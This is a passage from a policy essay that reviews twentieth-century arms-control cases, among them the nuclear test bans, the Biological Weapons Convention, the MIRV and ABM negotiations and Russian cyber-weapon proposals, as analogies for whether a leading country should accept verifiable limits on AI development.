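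The limited test ban solved the verification problem by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to verify. Each country could detect most tests above ground from outside the other's territory, using aircraft that collected radioactive dust and instruments that recorded sound waves. A limit on the largest AI data centres would have some of the same advantage, because satellites can find them.

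When the Senate debated the treaty, supporters and opponents judged who was ahead by different measures. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pointed to the size and variety of the American arsenal. He argued that the treaty would slow Soviet progress and prolong American superiority, because underground testing was more difficult and expensive and the United States had more experience of it. Opponents pointed to very large bombs, in which the Soviet Union was ahead after its 1961 tests. Teller also feared that the Soviet Union had learned more than the United States about how nuclear explosions affect missile defences, and that the treaty would stop American scientists from catching up.

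The Soviet Union did lead in very large bombs, but American planners saw little use for them because several smaller, more accurate weapons could do more damage. The argument about missile defence was harder to answer because nobody could fully test a defensive warhead underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the government kept up an active underground testing programme, maintained its laboratories, improved its detection methods and stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

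The United States had expected the 1963 test ban treaty to reduce fallout, slow Soviet progress and limit the number of new nuclear powers. Fallout did decline, but the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about twice as many tests after 1963 as before, nearly all of them underground. American designers later produced the compact warheads that let one missile carry several. The treaty slowed Soviet designers less than McNamara had hoped. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. The treaty was easy for the United States to accept because it left the country free to compete where it was strongest, but it did little to stop the competition.

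### The same argument in 1999

President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, on 24 September 1996. By then the United States had carried out 1,030 tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 45 by China. It had stopped testing in 1992 and was spending billions of dollars a year to maintain its warheads with computer simulations and laboratory experiments.

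Clinton's officials argued that the treaty would preserve this advantage. No other country had as much test data or could simulate explosions as well. The ban would also make espionage less useful, because a government that copied an advanced American warhead would find it difficult to trust the weapon without testing it. A congressional committee reported in 1999 that China had stolen information about such warheads. In AI terms, the treaty would have slowed diffusion as well as China's own research.

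Opponents in the Senate, led by Republicans such as Jon Kyl, replied that a ban would not preserve the American position. Warheads age, and nobody knew whether simulations could replace tests over several decades. American allies also depended on those warheads, so doubts about them would matter more than doubts about another country's. Russia or China might learn something from explosions too small to detect. The treaty provided for 321 monitoring stations, and for inspections if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agreed, but neither the stations nor the inspections could rule out very small tests.

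Supporters and opponents of the treaty disagreed partly about what a country could gain from tests too small to detect. Supporters said such tests would be of little use for designing a new weapon, and that a state with less experience would learn least from them. Opponents thought Russia had enough experience to benefit. Both could be right, in which case the treaty would have protected the American lead over China better than the American lead over Russia.

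On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, leaving it 19 short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The vote reflected more than senators' views of the American lead. Sixty-two senators had signed a letter asking for a postponement, but the two parties could not agree on terms, and hearings lasted only a few days.

After the refusal, the United States continued to observe the test ban in practice. It therefore accepted most of the treaty's restrictions without gaining the right to request inspections, which applies only once the treaty is in force. That can't happen without American ratification. When American officials said in 2019 that Russia was probably carrying out very small nuclear tests, they could not use the treaty's inspections to check. Fear of cheating is a weaker reason for a leading country to refuse a treaty if it intends to follow the treaty's limits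 anyway.

### Giving up biological weapons

At the August meeting of the 1946 atomic talks, Hancock worried that there was no known way to control biological weapons, so the United States could propose at most "a mere convention". Governments signed such a convention in 1972.

By the late 1960s the United States had an advanced biological weapons programme. Trials in the Pacific had shown that aircraft could spread germs over very large areas. President Richard Nixon ordered a review in 1969. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using biological weapons, but on 25 November Nixon renounced them, ordered the destruction of the stockpile and confined research to defence. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970.

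Nixon had several reasons for renouncing biological weapons. Germs take days to make people ill and can spread in unexpected directions, so they are of little use on a battlefield. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. He also wanted to answer public criticism of American chemical warfare, including the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, without giving up chemical weapons altogether.

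The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, also warned that biological weapons might give weaker states a power to kill similar to that of nuclear weapons at a fraction of the cost. The expense of nuclear weapons favoured the United States because few other countries could afford them. He argued that further American research on biological weapons would show weaker states how to develop them and make them seem respectable, so the better the American programme became, the more it would eventually help other countries.

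Biological weapons are an exception to the idea that a leader should protect any lead. If rivals can copy a technology cheaply, the leader may be safer when nobody develops it. The biological precedent is therefore a stronger argument for limiting AI abilities that would mainly help weaker attackers, such as designing pathogens, than for a general slowdown.

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, but dropped that demand in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972, bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch had refused to accept such a veto for atomic weapons.

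### The Soviet violation

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian laboratories and factories that worked on diseases including plague, anthrax and smallpox. Biopreparat and the military sites together employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

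American intelligence suspected the truth within a year but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed how large the programme was. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The enormous violation had gone on for almost two decades before the other side could establish it. In Gan's model of AI, the response window is less than a year.

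The lack of inspections may also have encouraged the violation. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their programme. He changed his mind only after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991. Inspections might have removed that excuse much earlier, though a government determined to cheat might well have ignored the findings.

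The United States had expected to lose little by giving up biological weapons and to discourage other countries from acquiring them. It did save the cost of a programme it did not need, and most countries never built one. But Iraq, which had signed the convention without ratifying it, filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin in 1990, and the Soviet Union gained a large lead after the United States left the field. This lead brought no known military benefit, partly because the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

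Nixon had ended the American programme before negotiations were complete, so the treaty was not the main cause of that reversal. The case still supports the premise that a rival may cheat on a large scale. Whether cheating makes a treaty a mistake depends on what protects the country that complies. A secret AI programme would be more dangerous than Biopreparat if it could produce a system able to disable the other side's nuclear forces, because that side would then lose its usual means of retaliation.

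Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, saying that it would not catch determined cheats and could expose the secrets of American biodefence laboratories and companies. The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry, so it had more commercial secrets to lose than any other country.

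## Limits the United States declined while ahead: multiple warheads, missile defence and cyber weapons

Between 1969 and 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union held the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The talks covered multiple warheads, where the Americans had a clear lead, and missile defence, where they had advanced designs but no working system. The United States kept multiple warheads out of the agreement and accepted tight limits on missile defence. It later rejected a Soviet proposal to limit missile-defence research and repeated Russian proposals for a treaty on cyber weapons.

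### A ban with a short shelf life

Early long-range missiles carried a single nuclear warhead. A MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) lets one missile release several warheads and aim each at a different target. With MIRVs, the United States could multiply its warheads cheaply without building more missiles, and could overwhelm any missile defence the Soviet Union built. President Lyndon Johnson approved the American programme in January 1965, and the first flight test took place in August 1968 (Kieninger 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). The Soviet Union did not deploy MIRVs until 1974.

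Satellites and radar could observe flight tests, but nobody outside could tell how many warheads a missile carried once it was in its silo. The two countries could therefore check a ban only while neither had tested MIRVs enough to rely on them. By June 1969 the United States had run seven tests and planned 21 more in the following year. It finished testing in the summer of 1970.

Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation, wanted to act before then. In the spring of 1969 he proposed a freeze called "Stop Where We Are", which would have halted the building of missile launchers and missile defences and banned MIRVs. His agency estimated that 79% of American land-based missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978 under the freeze, compared with 44% without an agreement, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group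 Meeting*.

A CIA official at the same meeting said that the freeze would be the easiest of the options to verify, because any new test or deployment would be suspicious. But Laurence Lynn, of the White House staff, warned that if the agreement banned nearly everything, every unexplained Soviet activity would cause alarm, and the United States could not respond without breaking the agreement. Smith's agency had calculated that even if the Soviet Union secretly added 300 missiles or 500 defensive interceptors, the United States could still retaliate more heavily than Robert McNamara, a former defence secretary, had thought necessary for deterrence.

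### Who wanted to keep the lead

President Richard Nixon never allowed Smith to present the freeze to the Soviet delegation, and in 1971 he told his military chiefs, "We are not gonna freeze ourselves." Nixon wanted to recover some of the nuclear superiority the United States had held in the early 1960s. He could not do that by building more missiles, so he hoped to do it through better technology.

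The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* record a June 1969 discussion of MIRVs. Nixon asked who would benefit if both countries stopped testing. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not think the United States would. When Nixon asked why MIRVs mattered, Wheeler answered that they allowed American missiles to hit more targets. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, thought one could argue that a ban would benefit both sides about equally. Smith asked whether the two countries would be better off with MIRVs in ten years. Soviet missiles could carry much heavier loads, and he thought both countries would be worse off.

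Wheeler (1969) explained his opposition more fully that August in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*. He argued that the United States needed MIRVs to cover a growing list of Soviet targets, including about 300 missile launchers then under construction. If the Soviet Union stopped building missiles, he thought the United States should promise in return not to build more either, not end its MIRV tests. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union had ended the nuclear test moratorium in 1961 without warning. His colleagues objected in principle to limits on technology, and Smith replied that arms control would make no sense if such limits were ruled out.

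Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had a different reason. In May 1969 he sent Nixon an analysis comparing how much damage each country could do after suffering a first strike (National Security Archive, 1969). According to the analysis, a ban on both MIRVs and missile defences would leave the American capability about where it would be without an agreement, but would raise the Soviet one by more than 70%. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) reports that Kissinger doubted a president would stand as firm in a crisis if the Soviet Union could retaliate more heavily. This objection is about relative gains, because the ban would have made the Soviet Union more secure without weakening America's ability to retaliate.

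Laird later defended MIRVs as the only affordable choice. In a 1985 essay quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), he wrote that many members of Congress were hostile to defence spending, while the Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly. The Soviet Union built 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the talks, and the United States had stopped at 1,054 land-based missiles. On this account, the United States wanted MIRVs more to avoid falling behind in total strength than to extend a lead. The two motives are hard to separate, because the United States led in MIRVs while its lead in missiles was shrinking.

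### The proposals of 1970

In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend the deployment of strategic weapons immediately. The administration was still deciding what to propose. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*, Kissinger (1970) had asked officials to prepare four possible positions, only one of which banned MIRVs.

When talks opened in Vienna that month, the United States did propose a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, but not on producing them, that would have required inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and had no inspections.

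Each version suited the country that proposed it. Under the American version, the United States, which had almost finished testing, could have kept making MIRVs and stored them in case the agreement collapsed, while the Soviet Union could not have developed any. Under the Soviet version, the Soviet Union could have caught up through testing, while the United States would have had to stop making weapons that were ready for use. The United States also could not have reliably checked the Soviet version's ban, since factories and silos are much harder to observe than test flights.

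Kieninger concludes that Kissinger included inspections to ensure that Moscow would refuse, while still satisfying a Congress that wanted a ban. Arms Control Wonk blames hard-liners in both capitals, arguing that they wanted MIRVs and arranged the negotiations to avoid a ban.

John McCloy, who chaired a committee of outside advisers on arms control, tried to revive the idea of limits on multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) in December 1970. He told Nixon that every American proposal to ban test flights had required on-site inspections, which would add little to what American surveillance could already detect. He also warned that the Soviet Union seemed to be starting its own tests, so the last chance for limits was "rapidly slipping away". The committee suggested a temporary standstill in which the United States would stop deploying MIRVs and the Soviet Union would stop testing them. The United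 States would promptly resume deployment if the Soviet tests resumed.

Kissinger (1970) replied that the administration was still studying the matter but doubted that Moscow was serious. Soviet delegates had been "extremely coy" when the Americans questioned them about a ban. The two governments never tried the standstill.

### How the lead in warheads turned out

The SALT I agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads. According to the Defense Department's official history, the ceilings for land-based missiles were 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union could also have more missile submarines, 62 compared with 44. American officials justified the difference by citing the American lead in warheads. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, calculated that the permitted American missiles would carry about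 5,900 warheads and the Soviet ones 3,700.

State Department officials had warned that this advantage would not last. Spiers (1970), in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, predicted that without a ban the United States would move ahead rapidly in the early 1970s. The Soviet Union would then benefit more, because its largest missile could carry seven times the payload of the American Minuteman and therefore more warheads. He expected the Soviet Union to have up to 3,600 warheads by 1975 and 4,600 by the end of the decade.

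The table gives approximate totals from Pentagon estimates of the period. They include weapons on bombers as well as missiles.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 4,000 | 1,800 | 2,200 |
| 1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 | 3,200 |
| 1974 | 7,700 | 2,500 | 5,200 |
| 1976 | 8,400 | 3,300 | 5,100 |
| 1978 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| 1980 | 9,200 | 6,000 | 3,200 |

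Soviet deployment started later than Spiers feared but went further. Even so, the American lead in total warheads was larger in 1980 than in 1970. The two countries were not almost level until 1990, when the United States declared 10,563 warheads and the Soviet Union 10,271 under the counting rules of a later treaty. Someone who judges the refusal by total warheads could reasonably call it a success for at least a decade.

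But the lead disappeared much sooner in land-based missiles, which were the most accurate and could strike fastest. By 1990 the Soviet Union had 6,612 warheads on these missiles and the United States had 2,450. When each missile had one warhead, an attacker had to use at least one missile for each one it destroyed. With up to ten warheads on each of its 308 largest missiles, the Soviet Union could in theory aim almost three warheads at every American silo. Smith's agency had forecast this in 1969, when it estimated that 400 large Soviet missiles could carry 3,200 accurate warheads by 1978.

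American planners spent much of the late 1970s looking for a way to protect their land-based missiles. President Jimmy Carter approved a plan to move 200 new missiles among 4,600 shelters in the western desert. Ronald Reagan later abandoned it and eventually put 50 of the missiles in existing silos. The danger may have been smaller than it looked. The physicist Pavel Podvig later used Soviet documents to argue that Soviet missiles were less accurate than American intelligence had believed, and American submarines could have retaliated in any case. The main harms were therefore expense and anxiety, though the incentive to strike first in a crisis was dangerous for both countries.

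Kissinger changed his position as the Soviet programme advanced. In the spring of 1973, he warned Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that unlimited Soviet MIRVs could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. Nixon approved a proposal to freeze MIRVs on land-based missiles, which would have left the United States with 350 MIRVed land-based missiles and the Soviet Union with none. In return, the Soviet Union would have kept its larger missile total. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, flatly rejected it. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

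In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford met and provisionally agreed to limit each country to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. Four years earlier the two governments had been discussing a ban on such missiles. After the 1974 meeting Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world", but Arms Control Wonk argues that he and the other main participants had known well what the consequences would be. In 1993 the United States and Russia signed a treaty banning MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never took effect.

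The MIRV case weakens the strategic-lead argument because the officials who wanted to keep the American lead, which was real and which a ban would have ended, gave too little weight to what the Soviet Union could do with the same technology. A lead is less valuable if the follower has another advantage, such as larger missiles, that will make the technology more useful to it once it catches up. In AI, a country with more factories or electricity might gain more than the present leader from equally good models.

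### Would Moscow have agreed?

The Soviet Union might have refused even a fair offer. It had rejected an American freeze in 1964, when it was well behind, and its leaders preferred to negotiate after reaching parity. Spiers acknowledged in 1970 that Moscow might not accept a ban that stopped it from catching up, because the United States had already tested enough to deploy MIRVs without further tests. William Hyland, one of Kissinger's aides, later called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of the talks and thought it had harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have overcome the Pentagon's resistance and then persuaded the Soviet Union.

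A ban might also have tempted the Soviet Union to cheat. At the meeting in June 1969, Wheeler suggested that the Soviets could test MIRVs on shorter-range missiles. A Pentagon memorandum in the National Security Archive mentions that MIRV tests were hard to distinguish from other tests, and recommends that the United States conduct its own without publicity. The CIA and McCloy's committee were more confident that cheating could be detected. A country that could not test openly would also have found it hard to trust a highly accurate new weapon.

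These doubts mean that an agreement may not have been possible, but they do not explain why the United States attached conditions that made one less likely. It could have made a better offer without pausing its own tests, just as Baruch had negotiated while the United States kept producing bombs. The best time for such an offer was 1969, before the Americans had finished testing and before the Soviet Union appeared to have started. As the American lead grew, a ban on testing became more one-sided and so less acceptable to Moscow. Waiting for a larger lead in AI before negotiating with China, as Anthropic advises, risks making an agreement less acceptable to Beijing for the same reason.

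### Why missile defence was different

In the same negotiations, the two countries agreed to limit anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which use interceptors to shoot down incoming warheads. The ABM Treaty of 1972 banned nationwide missile defences. It allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States soon closed its site in North Dakota.

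The United States' lead in missile defence was never as secure as its lead in MIRVs. Nixon's planned system, Safeguard, survived in the Senate in August 1969 only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. A year later, a motion to remove $322.2 million for additional sites failed by 47 votes to 52 (Voteview, *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 483*). In 1970 Spiers reported plans for 879 American launchers by the end of 1977, but thought the Soviet Union could have up to 2,100 by the end of the decade. Without a treaty, the United States therefore risked being outbuilt. Its position was similar in 1921, when a proposed limit affected ships that Congress might not have funded.

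The defences were also of doubtful value. MIRVs made it cheap to add warheads, and an attacker could use the extra ones to overwhelm the defences. The CIA thought the Soviet Union had scaled back its planned missile defences around Moscow because it realised a determined attack would defeat them. Kissinger privately admitted he had "no military rationale" for American sites to protect missiles. He and Nixon valued Safeguard mainly as something to trade for limits on Soviet missiles.

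Limits on missile defences were also easier to verify, because the defences needed large radars that took years to build and that satellites could see, so neither country had to admit inspectors. The ABM Treaty therefore restricted radars as well as interceptors. In ease of verification, a cap on large AI data centres would be closer to the ABM Treaty, while a ban on particular algorithms would be closer to a ban on MIRVs already deployed.

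The administration reached part of the agreement unintentionally. In April 1970 it proposed limiting each country to a defence of its capital. Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected the Soviet Union to refuse, which would have helped them ask Congress for more Safeguard sites. But the Soviet delegation showed interest at once. According to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, the Soviet Union formally proposed a separate ABM agreement that December, which would have left it free to keep modernising its missiles. Nixon held out until May 1971, when the Soviet Union agreed to accompany the treaty with some limits on offensive weapons. He used an uncertain lead in defence to obtain a concession on offensive weapons, as Goldstein and Salib would have the United States do with China.

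Nixon could still have had tighter limits on missile defence. In July 1971 the chief Soviet negotiator explored a complete ban, and Smith wanted to respond, but Nixon refused to reopen the May deal. The final treaty also removed the main public justification for MIRVs, that American missiles might have to penetrate a large Soviet defence. MIRV deployment went ahead anyway because the Pentagon still wanted to hit more targets. Smith had told Nixon in 1969 that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The same thing had happened with cruisers after the Washington treaty.

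The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build a defence against small attacks by countries such as North Korea. The United States lost little that it could have built or afforded when it gave up a broad missile defence in 1972. The case suggests that a leader can safely accept limits on a technology if its lead is doubtful and cheating is visible. It does not show what a leader should do about a technology that works as well as MIRVs did.

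### The laboratory limit at Reykjavik

In March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. The Soviet Union was well behind in computers and electronics and feared it could not keep up. According to Burr, government lawyers strained to reinterpret the ABM Treaty as permitting the development of space-based defences. Reagan said the traditional reading could "interfere with" the programme.

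Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. They discussed halving their long-range nuclear forces within five years and making far deeper cuts in the next five. The American version would have eliminated all ballistic missiles, and at one point they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons entirely. Gorbachev would agree only if both countries kept to the ABM Treaty for ten years and tested space-based defences only in laboratories during that time. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

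Reagan regarded his missile defence programme as insurance against cheating and against other countries acquiring missiles, and he offered to share the technology. Gorbachev did not believe him and pointed out that the United States would not even share dairy equipment. A government that was restricting chip sales would face similar disbelief if it offered to share a lead in AI.

Some of the best evidence for refusing is that the United States rejected the laboratory limit and still obtained large reductions from the Soviet Union, a follower under economic strain. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on missile defence a condition for eliminating intermediate-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed a treaty to do so that December. Another treaty, signed in July 1991, cut long-range nuclear forces substantially without restricting the American missile defence programme.

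However, Gorbachev gave way partly because his scientists had persuaded him that the American programme was not a serious threat. The physicist Andrei Sakharov compared a shield in space to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces bypassed in 1940. He and others argued that the Soviet Union could overcome such a shield much more cheaply than the United States could build it. A country that is behind has less reason to give way over a technology it expects to be decisive.

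The lead that Reagan protected also turned out to be worth little. By 1993 the programme had cost about $30 billion and had not produced a space-based weapon ready for deployment. Confining research to the laboratory for ten years might have slowed some experiments, but it would have delayed few defences that the country actually obtained. Reagan may have given up an extraordinary agreement at Reykjavik, but it might also have collapsed within months. The proposal to eliminate ballistic missiles alarmed American military leaders and European allies, and Moscow and Washington had not settled which weapons the later cuts would cover.

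### Cyber weapons

Russia, again the country that was behind, sought limits on cyber weapons in September 1998. Its foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to the United Nations that information weapons might become as destructive as weapons of mass destruction, and proposed a resolution as a step towards banning the most dangerous kinds. The General Assembly passed a weaker version that December, asking governments for their views. Russia raised the subject again every year. In 2005 the United States cast the only vote against its resolution. In 2011 Russia published a draft convention and, with China and two Central Asian states, proposed a code of conduct.

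American officials argued against a treaty on cyber weapons because inspectors would have nothing to count, since a government can store an attack program on an ordinary computer and the same knowledge serves attack and defence. Governments can also work through criminals and deny responsibility. The officials suspected that a treaty would legitimise censorship, because Russia and China spoke of "information security", which included political content as well as damage to computers. They preferred to apply the existing laws of war and to cooperate against cybercrime.

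The United States was also ahead, with the best-funded intelligence services and companies that supplied much of the world's technology. Richard Clarke, who coordinated cyber security policy in Bill Clinton's White House, later admitted that he had rejected the Russian proposal, which he had considered largely propaganda. By 2010 he was more worried about how heavily the United States depended on vulnerable networks, and he favoured a narrower agreement against attacks on civilian infrastructure.

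For some years the United States benefited from being free to use cyber weapons. A program called Stuxnet, which experts and former officials attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, delaying Iran's nuclear programme without an air strike. The kind of treaty Russia proposed would have prohibited such an attack, although a country willing to attack in secret might have ignored the treaty.

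The United States' superior cyber weapons later helped its rivals directly, as Meselson had warned that biological weapons research would. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency. North Korea used one of them in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disabled more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Russian military intelligence used the same tool the following month in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage.

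Rivals also developed cyber capabilities. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had been inside the networks of some American infrastructure companies for at least five years, apparently preparing to disrupt them in a conflict. The United States probably still has the most capable cyber forces, but its lead in attack did not extend to defence, and it is more exposed than its rivals because so much of its economy depends on computers.

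Even so, a treaty would probably not have prevented much of this. In 1998, the year of the first Russian proposal, American investigators were tracing a long series of break-ins at military and research computers to Russia. In July 2015 Russia, China, the United States and other governments endorsed voluntary UN rules against damaging critical infrastructure in peacetime. That December hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, which the United States and its allies later attributed to Russian military intelligence.

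The cyber case therefore gives a leading country good reason to refuse a treaty that nobody can verify, but much less reason to expect that refusing will preserve its lead. A thief can copy an AI model as easily as a hacking tool, though a treaty on AI could at least limit chips, which inspectors can count.

A narrower agreement had some success. In September 2015, after the United States threatened sanctions, Xi Jinping promised President Barack Obama that China would not use hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. The security company FireEye recorded a sharp fall in intrusions by groups based in China, though the fall had begun a year earlier. By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the promise.

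## What studies of many arms-control agreements find

Historians can study Germany's refusal at The Hague because Russia called a conference and delegates argued in front of each other. If a leading country makes clear that it will not discuss a limit, nobody may ever propose one, leaving little to study. Signed agreements are easier to count. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* finds about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only slightly more common than wars between states. That total leaves out proposals that were turned down, so it cannot show how often leading countries refused. Weisiger's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024) notes that much of the discussion concerns technical problems such as verification, and instead examines why adversaries negotiate at all.

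Writers also choose cases that suit their argument. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites American and Soviet limits on strategic arms, along with the ozone and climate treaties, as evidence that rivals can agree. Either side can find an example in Soviet conduct, since the Soviet government violated the Biological Weapons Convention and later destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under inspection.

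When restraint follows a treaty, the treaty may not have caused it. *Arms control agreements*, a statistical thesis on treaties between 1816 and 1987, found that treaties controlling armaments tended to come at times of lower military spending than treaties on the conduct of war. Governments may sign limits when they already want to spend less.

### Why inspections can prevent a treaty

In 2016 the world spent $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of its output, on its armed forces. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals do not agree to save more of that money. They argue that the main obstacle is that the access inspectors need to detect cheating may also expose weaknesses an enemy could exploit. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a country can prove it is complying by letting the other side inspect.

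In their model, one country can try to arm in secret while another watches it. Without a deal, the first country arms, and the second either tolerates this or responds with an attack or a build-up of its own. All of this is expensive, so a deal creates a saving that the two can share. A country caught cheating loses its share. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, a deal can deter cheating if

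p × S ≥ λT − k

Here S is the saving and p is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because monitors notice it or because the new weapon appears. The symbol λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, T is how much better success is than being caught, and k is the cost of the work.

Suppose S is 5, T is 100 and k is 1. If secret work has a 2% chance of success, a period of cheating is worth 1, and a 20% chance of exposure deters it. If the chance of success is 4%, cheating is worth 3, and the chance of exposure has to be 60%. A technology that a country can develop quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

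Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. If spies and satellites can meet it, the two countries can sign a treaty without inspections. Otherwise the country under suspicion has to admit inspectors, and the treaty must also meet a security requirement: the other side must not learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its forces than to keep the treaty. No treaty is possible if deterring cheating takes more access than the inspected country can safely give.

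In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, even when one side could arm quickly and the other would respond slowly. With perfect monitoring, the slower side would learn of any cheating at once and would be no worse off than without a deal. This is less reassuring for a country that leads in AI and has stopped its own development. If it has dismantled its chip clusters under the treaty, it would respond to cheating more slowly than it could have without one.

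### Three tests of the theory

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq's weapons programmes after 1990, the arms talks between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The United States took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and invaded in 2003. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that a country in their model stays closed to protect itself in a conflict, not to conceal its arming. If China refused to admit inspectors, that would therefore be weak evidence of a secret AI project.

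Between the wars, the naval powers could watch each other's shipyards and signed limits on large warships. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors. Inspections had worked in Germany after 1919, but Britain did not want them at home because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. One minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen the shortage, it would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise of protection.

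During the Cold War, the United States began negotiations on intermediate-range missiles by demanding inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would see American stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round of talks, they asked for access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. The Soviet government had also decided that inspections would embarrass its military more than weaken it, and the two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

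The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but fear of inspection did not necessarily cause 40% of all arming. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for their variety, and some have other explanations. They attribute the difference between the failed missile freeze of 1964 and the success of SALT I in 1972 to better satellites. But Moscow's reluctance to negotiate before reaching parity may explain the 1964 refusal just as well.

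Coe and Vaynman doubt that a desire for superiority can by itself explain why countries refuse treaties. A country that wants superiority should still prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, so it could offer a treaty that preserves its lead. This is a good objection to a leader that rejects every treaty, including a freeze, but it is weaker for AI than for missiles because developing AI also earns money. A halt saves a government the cost of an arms race but deprives its companies of revenue, which leaves less for the two sides to share.

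### What inspectors could take from a leader

The most valuable secret in an AI leader's data centres may be how it trains its models. An inspector who examined a training run closely might learn the methods that put the leader ahead and pass them to the follower. The follower has fewer such methods to lose, so equal inspections could harm the leader more.

Gan's simulation leaves out leaks from inspections, because its monitoring cost covers only resources. Under Gan's simpler formula, if such leaks doubled the rate of diffusion, the follower in the main example would catch a paused leader in about eight months instead of 12. That is not far above the 6.89-month window at which Gan's baseline agreement fails.

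Inspectors who count chips learn little about training methods, but inspectors who audit what the chips are doing could learn a great deal. One solution would be a device, modeled on the missile-factory sensor, that reports only whether a training run is permitted. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspectorate that tells each side only whether the other is complying, but they warn that a rival might infiltrate it, as the CIA did in Iraq. The risk of inspectors learning secrets is therefore a good reason to refuse intrusive audits until such safeguards work, but a weak reason to refuse a treaty that inspectors can check mostly by counting chips.

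China may find inspections just as threatening, for different reasons. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a closed state, especially at government or military sites, because they reveal more that outsiders do not already know.

### Whether unequal rivals reach agreements

None of these studies directly tests how a technological lead affects a country's willingness to sign. Bonin (2015), in *Balance of Force, Balance of Mind*, wrote that political science lacked a strong theory of why rivals accept limits at all. The closest evidence is about power in general.

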